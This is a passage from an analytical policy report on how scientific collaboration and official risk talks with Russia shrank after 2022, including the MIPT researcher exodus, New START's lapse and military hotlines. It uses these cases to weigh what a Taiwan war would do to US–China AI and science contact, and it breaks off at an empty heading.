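The largest gap in the data is missing addresses. In OpenAlex, 60 percent of the world's papers from 2013 have no country attached to any author, compared with 42 percent for 2021, 35 percent for 2022 and 42 percent for 2023. Any comparison between 2013 and 2021 therefore mixes real changes in collaboration with better record-keeping. Ding's comparison of 2021 with 2023 is safer, because the proportion of papers without a country is almost the same in both years. About 87 percent of the Russian papers that OpenAlex could identify had complete addresses, but the sample excludes papers with no recognisable Russian address.

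Hladchenko tried to reduce this problem by counting only papers with at least one citation. That helps with older work, but the filter removes more of the new papers because they have had little time to be cited. This leaves the least data for the most recent years, which matter most for judging the effect of the war.

Papers from CERN's large experiments no longer name Russian institutes, so some joint work is also missing from the data. Ding's limit of 100 authors excludes most of these papers. Hladchenko describes no similar limit, so part of the apparent fall in multilateral physics papers with Russia may come from missing institute names rather than lost collaboration.

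Double appointments can instead inflate the count, because an author who lists institutes in both Russia and Germany can make one group's work look like a collaboration between two. The number of researchers who listed both a Russian and a foreign institution on at least one paper fell from 22,370 in 2021 to 19,477 in 2023. Ding interprets this decline as a weakening of cross-border links. But the total number of researchers publishing from Russia fell faster, from about 283,000 to 232,000, so double appointments became slightly more common among those who remained.

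That drop of 18 percent in publishing researchers affects every percentage in these studies. When Russia publishes fewer papers, a partner can keep the same share of them while losing many joint papers, or increase its share without gaining any.

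## Whether cutting ties achieved its aims

The fall in joint papers shows that contact shrank, but Western governments and institutions reduced contact as a means to four main aims: condemning the invasion, denying Russia military technology, pressuring its government, and standing with Ukrainian scientists. CERN's Council spoke mostly of its values. The US Department of State's *Imposing Additional Costs on Russia for Its Continued War Against Ukraine* (2022), a list of sanctions from 2 August, promises "severe consequences" for Vladimir Putin and his enablers. It also says that isolating Russia's technology sector would limit its contribution to the "war machine". In the first week of the war, a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU "stands with Ukraine and its people", according to Scientific American.

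The same measure can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. Announcing a freeze condemns the invasion even if the freeze affects no Russian laboratory, but a freeze denies a laboratory technology only if the laboratory cannot get it elsewhere.

### The Ukrainian case for a full boycott

Maksym Strikha, a physicist at the Taras Shevchenko National University of Kyiv, called for "a complete boycott of the Russian academic community" when the front line was 30 kilometres away. He wanted Western journals to refuse Russian papers and international teams to exclude anyone with a Russian affiliation. He said Russian academics should face consequences for supporting Putin.

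Ukraine's Council of Young Scientists argued more narrowly, in a letter to the EU with more than 130 signatories, that the EU could not fund "institutions subordinated to Putin's regime" and still act on its declared values. The Academy of Sciences of the Higher School of Ukraine pointed out that Russian academic institutions had not condemned the aggression. It wanted their staff kept out of international grant teams, conferences and leading journals.

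The argument about institutions is strong. The heads of more than 200 Russian universities had endorsed the war, and even institutions that looked civilian had military partners. One was Skoltech, the university that MIT helped to found. According to the US Department of State, its endowment contributors included makers of Russian tanks and missiles, and it had worked with defence companies on composite materials for tanks. The day after the department made these claims, Skoltech's president told staff that the institute did no secret research for the military (Skoltech, *President's address*, 2022). Both accounts can be true, because a tank maker can use research that is not secret. MIT therefore could not have kept the partnership purely civilian just by avoiding classified projects.

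Strikha's argument about responsibility is weaker, because many Russian academics did not support Putin. Thousands had signed the Russian scientists' letter against the war, including around 85 members of the Russian Academy of Sciences. A ban based on affiliation would punish them along with the university heads who backed the invasion. Ukrainian scientists could reply that signatures do not stop an institute from working for the army. That is a good reason to cut ties with the institute, but not to reject a signatory's paper on a subject with no military use.

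In 2022 the Atlantic Council argued, more practically, that a break would hurt Russian science because it depended on the West. It noted that Russia had the world's fourth-largest scientific and technical workforce and published strongly in materials science, artificial intelligence and robotics. But by the council's own figure, about three-quarters of Russian papers had no foreign co-authors. That figure understates Russian scientists' dependence, because they also needed foreign instruments and journals, but most Russian research did not need a Western partner's consent to continue.

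### The case for keeping contact

Five scientists in the United States, Canada and Britain, including President Barack Obama's former science adviser, John Holdren, made the best-known plea for restraint in *Let's not abandon Russian scientists*, a letter to the journal Science (Holdren, Fedoroff and colleagues, 2022). They welcomed the support for Ukrainian scientists but urged the West not to shun all Russian scientists for their government's actions. They argued that collaboration helps solve global problems, keeps people talking across borders and counters stereotyping and persecution, according to KTVZ's *Scientific collaboration with Russia begins to unravel*.

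The loss of Arctic data supports their point about global problems, since the West needs Siberian measurements for its own climate research. Their warning about shunning everyone was also justified, even though few governments had proposed doing so. Most Western rules left contact between individuals legal, but that contact shrank anyway once banks, airlines and cautious employers reacted.

Russian scientists who opposed the war also wanted cooperation to continue, but blamed Moscow for its end. They wrote in an open letter that Russia had condemned itself to isolation and that scientists could no longer do their work properly (Physics Today, 2022). Mikhail Gelfand, who helped organise the letter, hoped that sanctions could spare individual scientists.

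Eugene Koonin, a biologist at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, resigned his foreign membership of the Russian Academy of Sciences over its leaders' inaction. He then argued in *Science in times of war* (Koonin, 2022) for supporting Russian colleagues without endorsing their government. This is easy for someone writing a joint paper by email, but much harder for anyone who needs a laboratory in Russia, because the state usually owns the laboratory.

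In *The science world should keep talking to Russia* (2022), the former EU diplomat James Moran argued on political grounds that cutting Russians out of European science entirely would make change in Russia harder. But three decades of growing cooperation had not prevented the invasion, and Moran himself doubted that Putin would take much notice of the scientists' letter. If scientists have so little influence on the Kremlin, neither isolating them nor working with them is likely to change its policy. Contact may still be worth keeping for the science, or for its possible influence on a later government.

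### Condemnation and solidarity

Cutting ties clearly succeeded as condemnation, since an institution condemns the invasion by announcing the break and giving its reason. The cuts were also a stronger condemnation than a statement alone because the West lost something by making them. Germany's science organisations said they deeply regretted the consequences for science, which showed that they were giving up work they valued.

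Russian officials received the message but publicly interpreted it differently. Skoltech's president told his staff that the West wanted to exhaust Russia's intellectual potential, and called the sanctions a kind of recognition of the institute's work. In July 2026, according to the newspaper Izvestia, Putin's adviser Elena Yampolskaya said that Russian science was of such high quality that nobody could "cancel" it. Such statements are meant for a Russian audience, so they do not show what scientists privately think.

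If helping Ukrainian scientists means doing what the young scientists asked, the West did about half of it. Their letter asked the EU to keep Russia out of Horizon Europe, Erasmus+, CERN and ITER. Russian institutions lost their place in Horizon Europe, and CERN ended its agreement with Russia more than two years later. But Russian students can still apply to Erasmus+, and Russia is still a full member of ITER. The wider request, to stop publishing researchers from Russian institutions, failed almost completely.

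The break also spared some Ukrainian scientists from working on projects with institutes that backed the war. That is a real benefit, and the Ukrainians who asked for it can best judge its value. But it did not give displaced scientists salaries or laboratories. Alexander Kabanov, a Russian-American chemist who organised an anti-war letter from Russian scientists abroad, called for Western programmes to train Ukrainians and open laboratories to them. Holdren and his co-authors praised protected visa status for Ukrainians. Governments could provide this help without cutting ties with Russia, so it is not evidence that the cuts worked.

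### Pressure on the Russian government

Cutting ties could put pressure on Moscow only if it hurt scientists, the scientists blamed their government and said so, and the government cared. Of these conditions, only the harm to scientists is well documented.

The cuts could not have prompted the largest known protest by Russian scientists, an open letter dated 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion. MIT and the German organisations acted the following day. Some people who signed later may have had the cuts in mind, but there is no sign of a comparable protest after isolation began to affect their work.

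Speaking out also became more dangerous. *Special academic operation* (2024), by the exile outlet T-invariant, describes how the FSB persecuted the letter's signatories over two years. In September 2026, The Moscow Times' Russian service reported on another T-invariant investigation, which found that the pressure had grown. FSB officers summon academics for talks, and universities do not renew the contracts of people on unofficial lists of the "unreliable". The practice is especially common at St Petersburg State University. A scientist who blames the government for the loss of foreign partners therefore has good reason to keep quiet.

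Pressure also works better when the target knows how to end it, and Western governments never agreed on what Russia would have to do to regain its scientific ties. Russia is still fighting, and nothing in the public record links a change in its war policy to the loss of these ties. The much larger sanctions on trade and finance would make a small effect impossible to isolate, so one cannot be ruled out. But the Russian state has largely blocked the mechanism on which the case for pressure depends.

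### The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology

The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), often called Phystech, is the easiest place to examine whether cutting ties denied Russia military capability. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa proposed such a university to Stalin in 1946 to train people for the Soviet nuclear and space programmes. Eight Nobel laureates have worked there, according to Meduza's *Military research has isolated one of Russia's leading technical universities internationally* (2026), a republished T-invariant investigation. After the Soviet collapse, MIPT also trained many students for jobs at the world's leading technology companies.

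MIPT never stopped its military work. The US Department of State says that the university developed drones for the Russian army to use in direct contact with enemy forces, helped to design a visualisation system for fighter aircraft, had a laboratory that supported the military space sector, and won a defence ministry award for its research. These are accusations by a government imposing sanctions, but they fit MIPT's public record. The university has regularly signed cooperation agreements with defence ministry bodies and large arms companies, and in 2019 the Russian authorities set up a military training centre there.

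The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities and Revision of Entries on the Entity List* (2021) put MIPT on a US export-control list of military end users on 26 November 2021, three months before the invasion, for making military products for a military customer. In August 2022 the State Department went much further, freezing MIPT's property in the United States and banning Americans from almost any transaction with it, including providing services. MIPT is also among the 130 Russian, Chinese and Iranian organisations on the Pentagon's list of July 2026, according to the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва.

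T-invariant then traced what happened to the 577 researchers who worked in five of MIPT's schools at the end of 2021. BlackSeaNews, a Ukrainian site, summarised the results in November 2026.

| Outcome by 2026 | Researchers | Share of the 577 |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at MIPT | 250 | 43% |
| Moved to another Russian institution | 158 | 27% |
| Emigrated | At least 129 | 22% |
| Not accounted for in the summary | 40 | 7% |

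MIPT lost a far larger share of its people than Russian science as a whole, which by the best estimate was losing about 0.8 percent of its active researchers a year, or roughly 4 percent over the same period. Only the national figure subtracts arrivals, and physicists from a famous university find jobs abroad more easily, but these differences probably do not explain the whole gap.

The emigrants also had stronger publication records. They had a median of 1,090 citations and 57 papers, compared with 391 citations and 40 papers for those who did not emigrate. About 40 percent of the researchers who stayed at MIPT had no paper in the Scopus database from 2024 to 2026, compared with 12 percent of the emigrants. Some of that 40 percent may still do research but work on classified projects or publish in journals that Scopus does not cover. A former head of an MIPT laboratory also told T-invariant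 that publishing had become much harder for anyone who named a sanctioned employer.

MIPT's documents let staff give their affiliation as the "Moscow Center for Advanced Studies" when they cannot name MIPT. The centre has no website and no public information about itself. By the end of summer 2026, 28 of the 250 remaining researchers had used the name. A journal editor who wants to avoid sanctioned institutes would have to know that the name refers to MIPT.

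It is much less clear that Russia's military suffered the same loss as the university. At least 408 of the 577 researchers (71 percent) still work in Russia. Of the 129 known emigrants, 98 came from two schools, one named after the theoretical physicist Lev Landau and the other for biological and medical physics. The other three schools together lost only 31. The summary does not give the size of each school, so their rates of loss cannot be calculated, but the damage seems to have been greatest in basic physics and biology rather than in weapons engineering.

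The cuts were also only one reason to leave. Researchers had to consider the war itself, mobilisation and arrests. There is no similar university without sanctions to compare MIPT with, and Skoltech, which was also sanctioned by the US, kept an even smaller share of its staff. According to T-invariant's *From Boutique Research Institute to Science Strike Force*, 141 of its 358 researchers from 2021, or 39 percent, are still affiliated with it. But Skoltech had also lost its partnership with MIT, and it now has a new rector, an overseer appointed by the Kremlin and a new mission.

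At home, MIPT has become more important. In 2024 it received 2.5 billion roubles for basic research and did more than 5 billion roubles' worth of applied research and development, according to its annual report. In 2025 the state chose MIPT's microelectronics centre as one of ten leading research centres that will receive more than 300 million roubles a year, the university magazine За науку (2025) reported. In September 2026 MIPT and Shvabe, a state-owned optics group, announced joint work on energy-efficient microelectronics, according to the technology site CNews. MIPT's rector, the former science minister Dmitry Livanov, plans a technology park near the campus.

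This growth is partly a response to the sanctions. The State Department had singled out microelectronics because Russian weapons need them and Putin had repeatedly worried about access to them. Once Russia could no longer easily buy foreign chips and equipment, a university that might help replace them became more valuable. But larger budgets do not prove that the replacements work. If Russia is paying more for worse technology than it used to import, the sanctions have still partly achieved their aim.

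There is good evidence that MIPT lost talent and foreign contacts, but none that this weakened Russian forces in Ukraine. Outsiders cannot test that directly, because the relevant research is secret and export controls on chips and machine tools took effect at the same time as the academic cuts. National statistics do not settle the question either. Patent applications in Russia fell by more than a third between 2010 and 2023, and the number of researchers per 10,000 workers fell from 160 in 1995 to 98 in 2020, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia faces talent drain as war and repression drive scientists abroad*, a Ukrainian report that cites the Higher School of Economics. The number of researchers per 10,000 workers fell further, to 92 in 2024, but this decline began long before the war.

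The emigration figures also show a conflict between the aims of the boycott. Each scientist who emigrates is one fewer for the Russian state to employ. In April 2022 the Biden administration planned to ease visa rules to "rob" Putin of some of his best innovators, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in The Wire Science. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) estimates that at least 2,500 scientists had left Russia by January 2024. Most of MIPT's emigrants needed a foreign employer, and 79 of them found work in Germany, the United States, Britain or Switzerland. The full boycott that Strikha wanted would have kept people with Russian affiliations out of international teams, making it harder for them to leave.

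### What the boycott after the First World War cost

Data from Russia cover too few years to show how isolation affects science in the long run, but the break caused by the First World War can. From 1914, the war divided scientists between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Journals arrived late or not at all, and conferences excluded scientists from the other side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted those from the Central Powers to punish them for their part in the war effort.

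*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the damage using lists of the world's university scientists in 1900 and 1914, papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930, Nobel Prize nominations, and more than 2.5 million American patents.

After the First World War began in 1914, the share of scientists' citations going to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of work from their own country. This was probably because scientists no longer knew what the other side was doing, rather than because they refused to cite the enemy on principle. A refusal on principle should also have reduced citations of the enemy's prewar research, which did not fall in this way.

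To see whether this made them less productive, the economists compared fields that had relied on the other camp's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemistry belonged to the former group and American biology to the latter. In simplified form, the calculation is:

Effect = (change in biochemists' output after 1914) − (change in biologists' output after 1914)

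Subtracting the biologists' change removes anything that affected all American scientists equally, such as the disruption of the war. The full analysis, which does this across many countries and fields, implies that American biochemists published about 30 percent fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed in line with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on the other camp also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. In absolute terms, the output of the more productive half of scientists fell 5 to 15 times as much as that of the rest.

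The results held when the economists left out chemists, who had done the most weapons research, and when they compared only scientists within the same camp. But the economists treated the war and the boycott as one long interruption, so the 30 percent is not the effect of the boycott alone.

The United States was on the boycotting side, so the study is strong evidence that a scientific break can hurt those who impose it. But the West should expect to lose less from its break with Russia. German scientists had won more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before 1914, and Russia was far less prominent in science in 2022. Russian scientists also relied on Western research much more than Western scientists relied on Russian research.

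Russian scientists should also lose less than the scientists of 1914 did, because they can still read foreign papers, legally or through pirate libraries, and can work with China. They have lost more of what papers cannot provide, such as instruments, samples and conversations about unfinished work. If the older pattern holds, the damage will be greatest among Russia's best scientists and will reach technology slowly, probably too late to affect the fighting in Ukraine. The West will lose most in the few fields that depend on something only Russia can supply, such as access to the Siberian permafrost.

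## Official hotlines and risk talks in the same years

A war over Taiwan could interrupt government talks as well as joint research. Much of the contact between the United States and China on AI consists of such talks, mostly about risks. The closest Russian parallels are nuclear arms-control talks and military hotlines. After February 2022, the arms-control talks between Washington and Moscow stopped, but a few narrow channels for avoiding accidents stayed open, and the two militaries opened a new one. China has broken off both arms-control talks and military safety talks because of disputes over Taiwan, even when there was no fighting there.

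### The strategic stability dialogue

Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin launched a "strategic stability dialogue" in June 2021. Officials were to discuss how to lower the risk of nuclear war and what should follow New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. They met three times before the United States broke off the dialogue over the invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

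The United States stopped these meetings to protest against the war. It could do so alone, as the research funders did with their grants, because no treaty required the meetings. Restarting them was harder because Russia had to agree. In June 2023 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered Russia nuclear talks without preconditions. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, turned the offer down in January 2024 because the United States was arming Ukraine.

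### New START, from suspension to expiry

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on long-range missiles and bombers. The treaty let each check on the other through up to 18 on-site inspections a year, data exchanges every six months, and notifications when weapons moved or changed status.

Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the war prevented their return. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that its inspectors did not have equal access to American sites. It then called off a treaty meeting planned for Egypt that November. Russia first called this a postponement but later refused to set a new date because of American statements and actions on Ukraine, the Arms Control Association reported.

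On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia would resume it only if the United States cut off support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms-control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, replied that Washington was ready to discuss strategic arms "irrespective of anything else going on in the world", although his own government had broken off the strategic stability dialogue a year earlier over the invasion of Ukraine.

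NTI's *Risky Business* explains that Russia stopped exchanging data and sending most notifications, but American officials understood that it would keep to the treaty's limits and still announce missile launches. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the United States stopped sending most of its own notifications on 1 June 2023. In its report for 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) could no longer detail how many strategic weapons Russia had.

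In principle, Russia could have ended its suspension of New START at any time. But the treaty allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021. It expired in February 2026 with its checks still suspended, so neither government had to terminate it.

Nothing has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries discussed a successor. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant there was no dialogue on the subject. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

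The first sign of a return to risk talks came on 19 November 2026, when Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has less reason than Russia to accept limits. It has just over 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

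### The notices and phone lines that remained

Missile launch notices continued after the suspension of New START because a separate 1988 agreement requires them. Under that agreement, the United States and Russia must give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. American officials expected these to be the only notices Russia would keep sending, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 27 No. 09*.

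Russia even gave this kind of warning when it had no duty to. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said the rules did not cover a missile of that range, but that Russia had alerted the United States half an hour before the launch anyway. The Pentagon confirmed receiving a short warning through nuclear risk-reduction channels. Russia had an obvious interest in keeping Washington from mistaking the launch for a nuclear attack. The 1988 agreement did not expire with New START, though it is unclear whether both countries have kept sending notices since February 2026.

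The two militaries also opened a new phone link within days of the invasion. This "deconfliction line" connects the US military's European Command with the Russian defence ministry and is meant to keep their forces from colliding or misreading each other. Staff-level officers answer it on the American end, and the Russians picked up when the Americans tested it, according to an AFP report in The Moscow Times (2022). The line was probably modelled on a similar one in Syria, where American and Russian forces had operated close to each other for years, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War*.

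Apart from tests, the two militaries used the Ukraine line once in its first nine months. The Americans called to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure, according to an official cited in Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*. The Jerusalem Post's version of the report says they did not use it when a stray missile landed in Poland, a NATO member, in November 2022. American forces were not fighting in Ukraine and had few chances to run into Russian ones, so a single call does not show that the line failed. In Syria, where both countries still had troops, the American commander used the older line during the rebel offensive of late 2024, according to Meduza's *Pentagon says it used military hotline with Russia* (2024).

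More senior contact was slower to return. After the invasion, the two defence ministers, Lloyd Austin and Sergei Shoigu, did not speak for eleven weeks, until 13 May 2022. The best-known hotline, set up between the White House and the Kremlin after the Cuban missile crisis, seems to have mattered least. DW's *Ukraine war* (2023) reported that little was known about how the two governments were communicating, and in November 2024 Peskov said the presidents' line was not in use.

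### What China cancelled in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China claims the island as its own territory and objects to official foreign visits. Two days after Pelosi left, China announced eight countermeasures. The Foreign Ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) and the state broadcaster CGTN (2022) list them. The table shows when each kind of contact resumed.

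| Contact | China's step | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between regional military commanders | Cancelled | September 2024, by video |
| Defence policy coordination talks | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| Military maritime safety meetings | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| Climate talks | Suspended | November 2022 |
| Counternarcotics cooperation | Suspended | January 2024 |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Suspended | By June 2024, when a large charter flight took people back to China |
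| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspended | Unclear |
| Cooperation against transnational crime | Suspended | Unclear |

China said it had "cancelled" the military talks, but it left the underlying arrangements in place, so in practice all eight measures were suspensions.

The maritime safety meetings are the most important case for judging how China treats risk talks. Under a 1998 agreement, US and Chinese officers use them to review dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022) reports that China canceled them while its forces were holding exercises in six zones around Taiwan and firing missiles over the island. The risk of an accident was therefore unusually high at the time.

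Climate talks resumed after three months, when Biden and Xi met in Bali. The military talks took 17 to 25 months to resume, and other disputes besides Pelosi's visit contributed to the delay. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The next month China appointed a defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under American sanctions, and it then refused to let him meet Austin while the sanctions remained in force. Xi removed Li in October 2023 and, at a summit in California a few weeks later, agreed to restore military contact. Austin spoke to Li's successor, Dong Jun, in April 2024. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes the call as one of many efforts to improve relations.

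### Arms-control talks and Taiwan arms sales

The United States and China held a rare meeting on nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023. Washington proposed another round, but in July 2024 Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China would "hold off" because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). The talks have not restarted. Officials met quietly on the sidelines of larger gatherings in 2026, but they discussed an American accusation that China had resumed nuclear testing.

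In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos, and China again blamed American policy on Taiwan. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) calls this the first breakdown in military talks in a year. *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a similar threat in September 2026. Unnamed sources told the Japanese news agency Kyodo that Beijing would cancel Xi's visit to Washington to meet the American president if the United States first approved new arms sales to Taiwan.

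China was expanding military contact at the same time. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported that Yang Zhibin, who commands the Chinese forces facing Taiwan, met Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Pacific, for the first time around the start of September. They agreed that senior officers should be able to reach each other. Sing Tao, a Chinese-language newspaper, said the aim was to reduce the risk of miscalculation. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that when the two governments agreed to set up the AI incident channel later that month, they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

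### How far the contrast holds

Putin suspended New START over American support for Ukraine, and China halted its nuclear talks with the United States over American arms for Taiwan. The United States had itself walked out of the strategic stability dialogue with Russia. All three governments withheld arms-control talks in protest, so the practice is not specific to China.

Russia and China differed on contact meant to prevent accidents. Two incidents in early 2023 show this best, because neither took place during fighting between the countries involved. On 4 February, right after shooting down the Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between Austin and the Chinese defence minister, and China declined. On 14 March, a Russian fighter jet collided with an American drone over the Black Sea. Shoigu took a call from Austin the next day, even though the United States was arming Ukraine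 against Russia. These are only two cases, and the roles differed, since China saw itself as the injured party while Russia had just brought down an American aircraft.

China, unlike Russia, also has a reason to withhold safety talks. In June 2023 Li Shangfu said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace. On that view, safety talks help the United States by making its patrols near China safer. Russia wanted to keep American forces out of its war, and a hotline that prevents accidental clashes serves that purpose.

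The Chinese cases involved no fighting, which considerably weakens the contrast with the Ukraine line. China gave up little by cancelling meetings in 2022, since neither side intended to attack the other at the time. A way to prevent unintended escalation would matter much more to China in a war. The Ukraine line did not exist until Russia invaded, so nobody could have predicted its use from earlier meetings. China's record is therefore good evidence that it would suspend scheduled talks over a visit or an arms sale, perhaps even in the run-up to a war, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse an emergency call once fighting had started.

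The Russian record does not show how a deconfliction line would work in a war between the two sides it connects, because the American and Russian militaries were not fighting each other and wanted to avoid doing so. A similar line with China would have the same purpose if the United States only supplied Taiwan with weapons. If American forces defended the island, they would be fighting Chinese forces, and the line could at most help keep the fighting from spreading or turning nuclear.

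## What the Russian record predicts for US–China AI contact

American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI risks for more than two years after May 2024, although their countries were at peace. Most of the official contact that a war over Taiwan would interrupt is therefore only a few months old.

### Government talks on AI since 2024

The two governments first met to discuss AI on 14 May 2024 in Geneva. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to export controls on AI chips. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. China put its foreign ministry's North America department in charge, and Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to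 stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate.

That November, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI risks then stopped. A survey of Chinese expert opinion, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, calls the gap a two-year freeze. Geopolitechs describes Donald Trump's administration as lukewarm about AI safety talks and more concerned with chip controls.

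The governments agreed to start again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two sides agreed to set up the AI incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents, and hold another session in November. The two announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News reported that the governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

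Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said this covered "any military decisions" and then "major" operations, which would exclude most of what an army does. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), gives Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no agreement on military decisions. The governments have not published a text, so the claim that they reached one rests on Bessent's account.

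Neither account mentions the AI session promised for November or says that the incident channel has opened. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

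### The science agreement, unofficial talks and joint papers

The United States and China have had a science and technology agreement since 1979. An estimated 30 protocols between government agencies and 40 further agreements accompany it, in fields from agriculture to nuclear fusion. In December 2024 the governments extended it for five years from 27 August 2024 (Xinhua, 2024, *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years*). The extension covers only basic research (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*) and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI (Lan, 2024, *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*). It still covers climate research, oceanography and the collection of influenza data.

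Scholars and former officials kept talking about AI while their governments did not. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026 two of its participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals that included limits on AI near nuclear systems and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

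Joint research is by far the largest form of contact. About a third of American research in telecommunications and computer science from 2017 to 2021 involved China, according to figures from the data company Clarivate cited in *China, US Renew Science Pact for Another Five Years* (Gao, 2024). The figures are several years old, do not separate out AI and do not cover conference attendance. Still, they indicate a very different relationship from the one with Russia, which played little part in European computer science.

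### Patterns in the break with Russia

The table lists the patterns that could apply to China, with cases that don't fit them.

| Pattern after February 2022 | Main cases | Cases that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Funders and universities stopped voluntary support within days or weeks | MIT, German funders, the European Commission | The United States let existing projects finish |
| Fixed-term agreements lapsed on their expiry date | CERN's agreement with Russia, New START | CERN's agreement with JINR, which renewed automatically |
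| Hardware that both sides needed kept running | The space station, ITER | ExoMars, eROSITA, FAIR |
| Forums resumed with technical experts before ministers | The Arctic Council | The Barents Euro-Arctic Council, which Russia left |
| Contact between individuals stayed legal but shrank | Conference papers, joint papers with Europe | The steady American share in physics and astronomy |
| Narrow warning arrangements outlasted wider talks | Missile launch notices, the deconfliction line | Most New START notifications |

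These patterns are not equally reliable. The first is based on many independent decisions, since institutions in many countries stopped funding at once. The return of technical experts before ministers was seen in only one forum. The forecasts below are this report's own inferences from these cases and from China's behaviour.

### Grants and the science agreement

If China attacked Taiwan, American agencies and universities would probably stop funding joint AI projects with Chinese institutions within days or weeks, since they could act alone, as Western funders did in 2022. The effect would be modest, though, because the Pentagon already bans funding for research with listed institutions, including some Chinese ones.

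The science agreement would almost certainly lapse if a war were under way in August 2029. CERN's agreement with Russia would have renewed automatically, without a vote, but Washington and Beijing must both act to renew theirs. They have struggled to do so even in peacetime. They extended it for only six months in August 2023 and again in February 2024, as Han and Razdan reported. The second extension expired in August 2024, and they did not sign the new protocol until 13 December. Renewal also faced strong opposition in Congress. VOA reported that the critics included Marco Rubio, whom Trump had just picked as secretary of state.

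If war broke out well before 2029, the United States might not wait for the agreement to expire. The agreement lets either side cancel proposed projects over a "bad faith action", VOA reports, and an attack on Taiwan would give American officials ample reason to do so. AI research would lose almost nothing directly because the agreement excludes it. Climate and influenza research would suffer because they depend on observations that only the other country can make, and the damage would resemble the loss of Siberian climate data.

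### The AI dialogue

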